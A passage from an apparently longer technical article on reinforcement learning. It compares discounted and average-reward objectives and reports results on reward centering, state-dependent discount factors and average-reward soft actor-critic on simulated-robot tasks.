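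The constant g/(1−γ) doesn't help the agent choose if it is the same from every state. For a policy that earns an average of 8 per step, it is 800 at γ = 0.99 and 8,000 at γ = 0.999. If a neural network has to learn this constant separately for different states, small relative errors can hide the differences in value that the agent needs to choose between actions.

Wan and colleagues tested four standard discounted algorithms on 15 simulated-robot tasks and scored each policy by its average reward relative to that of a random policy. Raising γ from 0.99 to 0.999 lowered the score in 53 of the 60 combinations of algorithm and task, although not every difference was statistically significant. Adding 100 to every reward lowered the score in 59 of the 60. Adding a constant doesn't change how the discounted or average-reward objective ranks policies in a continuing task, so those losses came from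 the learning algorithms.

A remedy called reward centering subtracts a running estimate R̄ of the average reward. The agent compares its estimate V(s) of the current state's value with what happens next:

> error = reward − R̄ + γV(s′) − V(s)

It then uses this error to update both V and R̄. With centering, adding a constant to every reward no longer affected the algorithms. Performance still fell at high discount factors, but much less sharply, so the common term explains only part of the difficulty.

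Centering raised soft actor-critic's performance by an average of 158% across the 15 tasks, but most of that came from a 2,273% increase on Swimmer, a simulated swimming robot. Without Swimmer, the average increase was about 7%. *Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning for Multichain MDPs* extends centering to problems where the optimal gain depends on the state, by subtracting each state's optimal gain. The discounted values then stay bounded as γ approaches 1.

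*Average-Reward Soft Actor-Critic* (Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues, 2025) also uses Swimmer as its main example of the danger of a low discount factor. Ordinary soft actor-critic does poorly on Swimmer at the usual γ = 0.99 and solves it only after careful tuning. In tests by Wan and colleagues, raising γ to 0.999 improved soft actor-critic's performance on Swimmer by 685% but reduced it on 13 of the other 14 tasks. A single default γ is therefore unlikely to suit every problem.

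Letting the discount factor γ vary within a task may help. *AdaGamma* (2026) reports that a state-dependent discount factor earned more reward than a fixed one on three simulated control tasks, with both learning algorithms tested. The state-dependent factor also increased orders in a four-week trial of coupon recommendations at JD Logistics, while the overall level of coupon discounts was almost the same in both groups. In these experiments γ is a setting to tune for performance, which is compatible with wanting to maximize the average reward.

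Adamczyk and colleagues remove γ from soft actor-critic. Their version estimates the average reward and learns relative values. On six simulated-robot tasks, with 20 runs of each algorithm, it learned fastest and reached the highest final reward among four average-reward methods. It also did better than discounted soft actor-critic on the tasks shown, but that comparison appears only in a supplement that may not have been peer reviewed. The average-reward version also used an adaptive penalty for falls, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the objective.

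Earlier papers also reported that average-reward versions of standard algorithms outperformed the discounted originals on simulated robots. These results suggest that average-reward methods are at least competitive on such tasks, though the comparisons came mostly from papers introducing those methods and used scores close to the average-reward objective. The tasks also provide little evidence about one-off delays. In the tests by Wan and colleagues, a robot that falls can either recover or start again, so a poor early choice need not reduce its reward forever. An agent choosing between Near and Far cannot choose again, and its wait occurs only once.
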